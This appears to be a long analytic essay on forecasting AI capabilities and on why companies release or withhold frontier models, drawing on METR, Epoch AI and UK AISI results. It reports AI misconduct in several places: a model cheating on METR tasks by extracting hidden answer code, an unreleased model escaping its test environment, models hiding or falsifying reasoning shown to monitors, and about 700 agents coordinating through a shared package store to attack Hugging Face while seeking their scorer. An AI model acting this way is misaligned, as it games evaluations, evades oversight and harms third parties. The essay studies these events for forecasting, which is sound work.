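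Time horizon estimates for individual models are much less reliable than the estimated growth rate. In January METR (2026) enlarged the test to 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. In March METR (2026) reported that fixing one statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. By May it was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

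Some apparent jumps may come from measuring AI progress in time horizons, which rate a system by how long the tasks it can complete take people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 26 systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A slight improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while another tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, requires a much larger advance. GPT-5's horizon was already above the 2-to-30-minute range, so this effect can't explain the growth since then.

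Models can also make measurements of their capabilities unreliable by cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts, so observers had no firm figure for the model they would most want to use to predict GPT-6 Astra.

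### Work without an answer key

METR's tasks have answers a computer can check. In November, METR added some that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

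Other tests on real work support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation where Hong works, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that extrapolated METR time horizons at 80 per cent reliability were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal measurements and 41 times as long as Google's.

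Naam concludes that the famous charts greatly overstate what AI can do. They certainly overstate what it can do in a messy workplace, but a model that fails at office work may still be very good at breaking into computers, where success is easy to check. The score of zero on designing evaluations is a bigger problem for warning, because models would score zero whether they were one release or ten away from designing a useful evaluation.

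### The broad index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one number, allowing for some tests being harder than others. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On software engineering alone, Astra was three points behind Fable.

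Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in May 2026 the best models that anyone can download were 8 points, or about four months, behind the best closed ones, which implies a pace of roughly 2 points a month. At that pace, Astra's 4-point lead over Sol is about two months' progress. METR was testing Sol in late June and Astra was setting records in September, so by this measure Astra arrived about when expected.

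Over a longer period the slope has steepened, at least at one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used Anthropic's internal version of the index, found that the company's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, according to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The uncertainty was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

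With so few models, it is hard to tell whether the trend jumped once or became steeper for good. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a single jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR rejected the idea that there had been only a jump. If there was only a jump, the old pace is still a reasonable guide for forecasters, but if the slope has changed for good, forecasts based on the old pace will be further off every month.

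### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains problems meant to take specialists weeks. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a revised version in September 2026.

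Epoch published other readings between those two, and without them this would look like one of the most abrupt advances in the history of AI. The record was 19 per cent in late 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro raised it to 31 per cent in January 2026.

Those scores allowed a fairly good forecast. A straight line from 5 per cent in July to 31 per cent in January reaches about 66 per cent by September. A straight line is a poor choice for a score that can't exceed 100 per cent, so forecasters often extend the odds of solving a problem instead. Those odds rose from 5 successes for every 95 failures to 31 for every 69, an 8.5-fold gain in six months. Another eight months at that pace would multiply them by about 17, giving roughly 8 successes for every failure, or 89 per cent.

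The actual result was better than either projection, though Epoch's revision of the problems makes the comparison imprecise. Anyone who extended the line in January would still have expected models to solve most of Tier 4 by the autumn. The released models foreshadowed this advance because each solved some of the problems, and the tier had enough problems to measure the change. The progress of unreleased models in research mathematics was less public.

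Epoch saw a similar rise on a much more everyday test, in which models look at photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and reason about the assembly. The best score went from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months.

### The UK's cyber tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks and tests whether AI models can break into them unaided. One of these, The Last Ones, simulates the network of a small, weakly defended company and requires a 32-step attack. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

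Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 30 per cent of attempts, and no earlier model had completed it at all. The jump looks smaller when measured by the average number of steps completed. Mythos Preview averaged 22, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already averaging 16, half the attack. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish, and that AISI saw such skills as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy.

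AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can do, which has repeatedly grown faster than it forecast. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which raises a year's growth from about 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then also beat the new projection. AISI called their results "jumps".

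AISI meanwhile spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke in during every completed run.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, taking a median of 42.6 hours and $429 of computation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

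The conditions favoured the attacker in some ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop customers from using the models for hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than planned. The test was demanding in other ways, since the company network had no intentionally planted way in and its design had passed a security review, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Eleven successes out of eleven also leave the exact success rate uncertain, because a model that succeeded only 76 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of such a run. Even so, the difference from Sol is far too large to be luck.

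### One test against many

The security company Irregular gave Sol and GPT-6 Astra the same three sets of hacking tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, which tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and on CyScenarioBench, which tests whole attacks that require planning and recovery from mistakes. The table lists some of these results alongside those from Epoch AI and AISI.

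| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch index | 162 | 166 |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy | No successes | Every completed run |

The same two models appear two months apart on the first row and much further apart on the last. Both rows are accurate, because an index that combines dozens of tests barely moves when a model goes from failing one of them to passing it. An official who watched the index would have known roughly how much better the next model would be in general, but not whether it could get into a hardened network.

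The middle rows would have been more useful. Sol completed more than a quarter of CyScenarioBench, so in the summer of 2026 a specialist could have seen that a released model was already carrying out some whole attacks. A rise from there was likely. Predicting when a model would first beat the Zero Energy range was much harder, because that depended on where the range's difficulty lay, and nobody had published a result on it until AISI released Sol's failures and Astra's successes together. Even AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

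Even if AISI had published Sol's failures in July, they would not have been enough to answer the question. Outsiders would have learned much more from how many steps of Zero Energy Sol completed, as they did from the step count for Opus 4.6.

The most direct public warning of Astra's hacking ability came from its developer, OpenAI. Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level. That level applies to models that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. OpenAI based the announcement on its own preliminary tests of Astra, which Sol's customers could not have run.

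## Why companies release early, and what makes them hold back

OpenAI warned the public about Astra's hacking ability, then sold the model. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited Astra's preliminary test results as a sign of growing risk. The same day, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety, because an unreleased model had escaped its closed test environment. Astra was on sale by September 11, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that its users were using so much computing power that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan.

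Seventeen days later, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

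OpenAI faced mostly the same competitors on both dates, so competition alone can't explain both decisions. A company releases a model when it expects to gain more than it loses, and competition affects only some of the gains and losses.

### The condition for release

Roughly, a company will release a model now if

revenue + investment + feedback + recruits + being first > safety work + diverted computing power + copying by rivals + public and government reaction

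Each term is the difference releasing now would make compared with waiting. The condition leaves out the value of a warning to everyone else. The public gets that warning free when the terms favour a release, and no company loses money by failing to provide it.

Being first matters more when rivals are close. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. If a company expects its new model to lead for three months and spends two of them on extra testing, it gives up two-thirds of the period in which it can charge the most. With a year's lead, the same delay would take up only a sixth of that period.

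Computing power is the cost that changes most as AI improves. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for AI models' output seemed to be growing much faster than the supply of chips to run them. A company can't use the same chips to serve customers and run experiments at the same time. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a former researcher at a leading company, who reckoned that $100,000 of computing power might do work that would cost $1,000,000 in AI researchers' salaries.

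If customers would pay only $200,000 for that computing power, the company should keep it for research. But the ten-thousandth research agent is worth less than the first, because it spends more time waiting for experiments to finish or for people to make decisions. A sensible company would therefore move chips from customers to research only until one more chip would be worth the same in either use. It would probably raise prices, limit use or sell a smaller model before it stopped selling altogether.

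The other terms also shift as models become useful for AI research:

| Term | Today's products | Models that do much of the AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Large, especially before rivals catch up | Still growing, but small beside the profits from far stronger AI |
| Investment and recruits | Popular products attract both | Private demonstrations may be enough |
| Feedback | Customers find faults and uses that staff miss | The company's own researchers are expert users |
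| Being first | The first product wins customers | The first model to speed up research helps build the next one |
| Computing power | Serving customers slows research somewhat | Every chip could be running a research agent |
| Copying | Rivals can train on the model's answers | Rivals also get a research assistant |
| Safety work and reaction | Companies must prevent misuse and answer critics | Misuse is more dangerous and more jobs are at risk |

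Companies are already partway through this shift. OpenAI lists an automated AI researcher among its three main goals and thinks AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. People still decided which ideas to pursue and which systems to release.

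### OpenAI's case for gradual release

OpenAI has long argued that early release is good for the world as well as for the company. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that powerful AI would speed up change everywhere, and that people would cope better if they could adjust in stages. Releasing a series of weaker systems would give the public time to learn their benefits and faults, and governments time to write rules. OpenAI could also correct its mistakes while they were still fairly harmless, instead of having "one shot to get it right". The paper also argued that wide access would spread power and let more people contribute research.

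Safety researchers can also benefit from early releases. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* explains that people can prepare better for both technical and political problems when they have actual AI systems to think about.

But a release also informs rivals and investors. Google treated ChatGPT as an emergency and rushed out its own chatbot, and investors put large sums into the industry. An early product can therefore speed the arrival of the later, more dangerous system and use up some of the time the warning was supposed to provide. OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that might one day outweigh the benefits of release, along with helping malicious users and disrupting the economy. It said it would significantly change its plans if the harms came to outweigh the benefits.

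OpenAI still held the policy in April 2026. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Altman (2026), called iterative deployment "one of the most important things we've figured out." He wrote that society has to deal with each new level of AI ability in turn, which takes time. But he could also imagine periods when OpenAI would give users less power in order to make society more resilient.

The company has not announced a change since then, although it has become more willing to wait. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats use inside the company as a separate stage before public release, with its own tests and monitoring. A spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. This doesn't contradict the policy, because neither the 2023 essay nor Altman's principles limit how long OpenAI may use a model before the public gets it,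 so OpenAI could follow the policy while the public fell further behind.

### Models that companies held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only the smallest version, with about 124 million parameters, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Altman now calls the worry misplaced, but says it led OpenAI to the idea of gradual release. The Decoder reported that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, objected when the company portrayed its early caution as excessive. He considered the staged release of GPT-2 an example of the gradual approach OpenAI now favours.

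The delay reduced the public's warning only slightly, because OpenAI had published a paper and samples of the full model's writing in February. Anyone could read them and see roughly what the model could do. A company that keeps a model private can still choose to tell people about it.

OpenAI was quieter about GPT-4. Field and colleagues cite its statement that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before releasing the model in March 2023. During the last weeks of that period, Microsoft was already running an early version in its Bing chatbot, but users learned this only when OpenAI launched GPT-4 under its own name. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch's index for a year, which suggests that OpenAI could delay the release without falling behind, although nobody could have known beforehand how long the lead would last.

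Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, planned to make a safe superintelligence its first product and sell nothing before then. Investors gave it $1 billion within three months and valued it at $32 billion the following spring. This is a direct exception to Christiano's funding argument, in which profits from a weaker system pay for the stronger one. Investors will sometimes fund a company before it has anything to sell, at least while the sums are small by the industry's standards.

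By November 2025 Sutskever was less sure about the plan to release nothing. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now thought it more important to release AI gradually and in advance, partly because people find it hard to imagine very powerful AI until they see it. OpenAI had used the same argument about letting people adjust. He also thought the company might change course if the work took a long time.

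In April 2026 Anthropic said it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The model was the first to complete AISI's simulated attack on a weakly defended company. Anthropic instead gave access to large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers did.

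Few people could use Mythos Preview, but it gave more public warning than many ordinary products. Anthropic described what it could do, AISI tested it, and AISI says the results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 prompted international warnings about cyber attacks. Restricting access did not keep such abilities off the market for long, because OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5, which had similar hacking skills, the same month.

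### What AI researchers expect

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, many of them at leading AI companies, and asked whether companies would publicly release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, for example that it would depend on the company. On a broader count, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves.

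The most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a released model would help competitors. Ten participants mentioned the computing power a release would require, and six mentioned the risk that others would misuse or copy the model. One PhD student expected companies to keep their largest models private and use them to train cheaper ones for sale, a technique called distillation. Customers would then regularly get new products without having access to the best model.

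The most common argument against holding models back was money, which also came up in ten interviews. A startup founder said that "holding a model back is expensive" because companies must raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. Seven participants thought governments might intervene to stop companies from keeping such models to themselves. Others expected staff or spies to leak the secrets anyway, or thought companies would earn more by letting experts in other fields find uses for a model.

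The sample was small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and some participants had published on self-improving AI or were recommended by earlier participants. One author devised the categories alone, and Claude helped sort people's positions into them. The ten-to-four split is therefore weak evidence of how likely secrecy is. The reasons participants gave are more useful, because they show that people who know the industry see strong pressure both to release early and to hold back.

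### Whether the incentive to release will fade

In December 2026, Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that companies will end up keeping their models secret unless the law prevents it. He expects the downsides of release to grow sharply once AI is improving AI, known as recursive self-improvement. He wants a rule that would make companies release a model before using it to build its successor.

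One reason to hold back is that releasing a model takes tedious work. To sell a model, a company has to build filters against misuse, design an interface, arrange secure access with cloud providers, and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model to make slides and animated videos, which its own researchers don't need. This work slows down a company racing to build the next model. Patel also expects releases to become unpopular when each one threatens the jobs of another group of workers. A company that used the same model privately might avoid the backlash.

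Meanwhile, the benefits of early release would shrink, because reaching superintelligence first would be worth far more than a few more months of sales. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel citing a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness as evidence that this change has begun. Anthropic's own staff and systems reportedly account for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10 per cent in the first half of the year. The fund also estimates that more than 70 per cent of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude.

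The 70 per cent figure is less dramatic than it sounds. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion of the $7 billion it paid for computing power in 2024 on research and development, also about 70 per cent, and OpenAI released new models throughout that year. The growth in internal use is better evidence, but it doesn't show that Anthropic is neglecting customers, because internal and customer use can both grow quickly while a company is adding chips. For example, if customer use doubled while the internal share rose from 10 per cent to a third, internal use must have grown ninefold.

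Patel's prediction is also in tension with the fears of some employees, who told Mills they worried that executives would put profit before safety and release models that ought to stay private. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back even when it costs money, and gave the example of delaying a recent model's training to improve security. Both worries could be justified at different times, if companies release models too readily while they need customers and withhold too many once they don't.

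There is good evidence that rivalry still forces companies to release models. No model since GPT-4 has topped Epoch's index for much more than three months, although a company can stay ahead for longer by replacing its own model with a better one. OpenAI sold Astra within weeks of warning about it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that the update divided safety experts. Some praised its clearer risk categories, while the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments.

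This evidence comes from a period when companies gained more by selling models than by keeping them private, so it can't show what will happen when that changes. In a simple example with two equal companies, releasing a new model costs a company $6 billion in lost research, and a company that releases alone takes $10 billion in sales from the other. A company therefore gains $4 billion by releasing if its rival holds back. If its rival releases, the company loses $6 billion by releasing too, but $10 billion by holding back. So both release, although both would be better off if neither did.

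If the lost research rises to $12 billion, a company that releases alone loses $2 billion overall, and one that matches its rival's release loses $12 billion instead of the $10 billion it would lose by holding back. Neither company therefore releases. Companies stop releasing only when the cost passes $10 billion, so customers would see the same steady stream of products whether the cost was $6 billion or $9.9 billion. A long record of regular releases is poor evidence that they will continue, just as a low neutron count is poor evidence that a reactor is far from criticality.

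Real companies would probably change more gradually, first by rationing access or selling weaker models. A company that has fallen behind in research gives up less by releasing, so it may keep selling its best model after the leader has stopped. Anthropic is now a listed company whose shareholders expect revenue, which gives it another reason to keep selling.

Patel is probably right about which way the incentives are moving. He is less convincing about how far they will go, because the race he describes is very expensive and customers help pay for it. But to compete, a company only has to sell a model that is better than what customers can get elsewhere, even if it isn't the company's best. If all the leading companies keep their strongest models private, none of them loses customers by doing so.

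Governments can push companies to release a model or to hold it back. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer. SiliconANGLE (2026) described this as part of a shift in who decides when powerful models reach the market, and said it was unclear what the vetting involved. Some researchers in the interview study had expected governments to force companies to make models public, but in this case the government asked for a slower release because it was worried about hacking.

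### How open-weight models limit withholding

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, then run the model on their own machines or train it further, so its developer can't ration access or withdraw it. If open models are good enough, a company that stops improving its products will lose customers to them, even if all its commercial rivals have stopped too.

The threat to revenue is serious. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged in August that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Recent estimates put the best open models several months behind the best closed ones that outsiders can test:

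| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's two estimates of general ability suggest that the gap widened slightly, while AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from an earlier 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI compares the four-month gap in general ability to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which is large enough to matter to a customer with difficult work. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

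These figures depend on how testers run the models. Interconnects says the gap on Epoch's index has been roughly three to seven months since the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 came out in January 2025, but notes that such comparisons use simple, standard tools. Developers train their models to work with more elaborate tools, such as Claude Code, so the gap in everyday use could differ.

Suppose open models are six months behind a company's best product, and the company stops releasing anything new. If open models keep improving at the same pace, they will match the product in about six months, and the company will have to offer something better to keep its customers. But it could release a model only slightly better than the open ones and keep a far stronger one for itself, so competition from open models doesn't limit how far ahead its private models can get.

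Open models also give late warning. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. People who judged the danger by open models would have learned of such abilities months after the best closed models had comparable skills.

The lag could also grow if companies stopped releasing their best models. Open-weight developers can improve their models by training on a stronger model's answers, which gives companies one reason to withhold theirs. Without access to the leading models, open-weight developers would have only older ones to learn from and would have to make more of the advances themselves. They might then put less pressure on the leading companies just when the public most needed it.

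## How far unreleased models run ahead, and how much warning time that leaves

Open-weight models trail the closed models on sale, and those trail the models that companies are still testing or have decided not to release. Outsiders can't measure this second gap directly, so they estimate it from the training dates companies give, the results companies announce before a release, and what employees tell friends and reporters.

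### Estimates of the release lag

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions of that model, in mid-June and mid-October 2024, and Amodei didn't specify which he meant. The lag between training and release was two to five months if he meant the June version, or six to nine months if he meant the October one. He also didn't say whether "training" ended with the main run or with the later stages that turn a raw model into a usable one.

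The other figures in this table come from Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

| Model | Count starts | Count ends | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of the main training run | Release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | OpenAI's secret project Q* exists, November 2023 | Release, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, between January and April 2024 | Release, June or October 2024 | 2 to 9 months |
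| Claude Mythos Preview | Start of internal use | Publication of test results, April 2026 | About 1 month |

The two longest lags are probably overestimates. A model fresh from its main training run can't yet follow instructions well, so OpenAI had GPT-4's full capabilities for less than seven months. Q* may have been much weaker in November 2023 than the o1 that customers got ten months later. The Mythos lag is short because it ends when test results first showed outsiders what the model could do, although most of them still couldn't use it.

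Shlegeris also estimated that a crystal ball would have to see 2.5 months into the future to be as useful to him overall as a job at a leading AI company, which he says is close to the median view of the company staff he has asked. This differs somewhat from a release lag because it covers safety techniques and office politics as well as what models can do, and because an employee at one company still has to wait for news of the others. Shlegeris hears a lot of gossip, so someone who relied on newspapers would be further behind than he is.

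Some of what insiders learn early would help with forecasting. Shlegeris says that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to balance a model's size against its training data, before DeepMind published them. He also thinks OpenAI's staff realised well before outsiders that scaling up one promising kind of training, in which models learn multi-step tasks by trial and error, wouldn't by itself produce massive gains, which gave them a reason to expect slower progress.

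Competition has kept recent lags short. OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after it announced the preliminary test results, though it presumably had the model for some time before that. Shlegeris expects the lag to shrink further at first, then perhaps grow much longer if one company pulls ahead by using its AI to speed up its research.

A typical lag before release also excludes models that are never sold. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to use a growing number of their most advanced systems this way, possibly for as long as the systems are in use. The public might then learn about such a system's capabilities only from a later product, if at all.

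The lag can also differ between abilities of the same product. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 is far ahead of the older Opus 4.8 at skills such as writing code to exploit security flaws. When customers ask Claude Fable 5 for help with hacking, its filters usually detect this and pass the request to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performs about as well as the older model on those requests. This is a sensible precaution, but a customer who judged AI's hacking ability by Fable 5 would be at least a generation out of date, while their impression of its programming ability might be current.

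### Results from models that nobody could buy

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had achieved a gold-medal score at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems. The company launched GPT-5 in August, but AI Frontiers reported at the end of that month that customers would have to wait months for the Olympiad model.

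On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model worked from a list of about 4,000 problems, usually with a single prompt for each, which means it made progress on or solved about 9 per cent of them. Someone who tried it on ten of those problems picked at random would have had a 38 per cent chance of seeing no progress, so a brief test can miss much of what an unreleased model can do.

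Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported on August 10 that an unreleased research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a particular function equals zero, and a proof would give mathematicians the tightest possible bounds on the number of primes below a given size. During the attempt, the model raised the proven minimum share of those points that obey the hypothesis from 41.6 per cent to 67.2 per cent. Anthropic didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. On August 12, Scientific American published an article by Howlett, *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*.

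By November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced that he had worked out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased version of Claude. He also published millions of lines of code in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer. The proof is more than 250,000 pages long, according to Dupré (2026) in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*.

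The only notice came from the August announcement, a company's post about a model it wasn't selling. Someone who read it closely had less than 102 days' warning, because the proof existed before the public heard of it. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026) quotes Alpöge calling the timing of the announcement "horrible" but adding, "I just could not live if I waited even longer".

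The public can learn about an ability from announcements like these long before a product offers it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reported a "striking leap" in test scores when the company had no plan to make the model generally available. But companies choose what to announce, and proving a famous theorem is better publicity than finding a new way to break into a bank. People outside the companies who rely on announcements will probably learn about impressive, harmless abilities before dangerous ones.

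### What the companies have kept

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it was using a model it called Model 2, which was stronger than Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it heavily for coding, work by AI agents and generating data. Anthropic had no plan to release it and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to sell.

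Two measurements of Model 2's lead give rather different impressions. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, Model 2 was about 1.5 points above Mythos 5, with a wide margin of error. The best public models had been gaining about 2 points a month, so that lead is roughly three weeks of progress. The other measurement is CoBench, a set of 449 real research and engineering problems from inside Anthropic. *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that Model 2 solved 62.8 per cent of them and Mythos 5 solved 50.3 per cent. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85 per cent, so Model 2 had covered over a third of the distance from Mythos 5 to that mark. The test is noisy, though, since the earlier Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent, higher than Mythos 5.

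By November the descriptions had become much more alarming. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones and had found them difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted to stop.

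Both companies replied that safety might slow them down, and neither disputed the gap between released and unreleased models. Anthropic added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training.

The sources were anonymous, some wanted to change company policy, and "far more powerful" isn't a measurement. Anthropic's August figures show a small lead. But over the next three months, its research models went from a failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis to the proof that Alpöge announced, so the gap had probably widened, though nobody outside the companies can say by how many months.

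Mills also describes a compromise that some people favour, in which companies keep their strongest models to themselves and sell products built on them for science or office work. Shlegeris had worried about a similar arrangement, because customers find it harder to tell what a model is doing or how good it is when a company sells a finished research assistant instead of direct access to the model. Outsiders could therefore learn little about the model from such a product, even if it came out promptly.

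### A warning that came from an accident

The best evidence about one unreleased model became public because the model helped attack another company. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can turn known security flaws into working attacks. It had launched tens of thousands of agents (copies of a model working on their own) in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Some ran on the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol, and others on an unreleased model that OpenAI described as highly persistent.

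METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. While looking for ways to cheat, they found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and on July 11 about 700 of them were taking part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how OpenAI's software would score their work.

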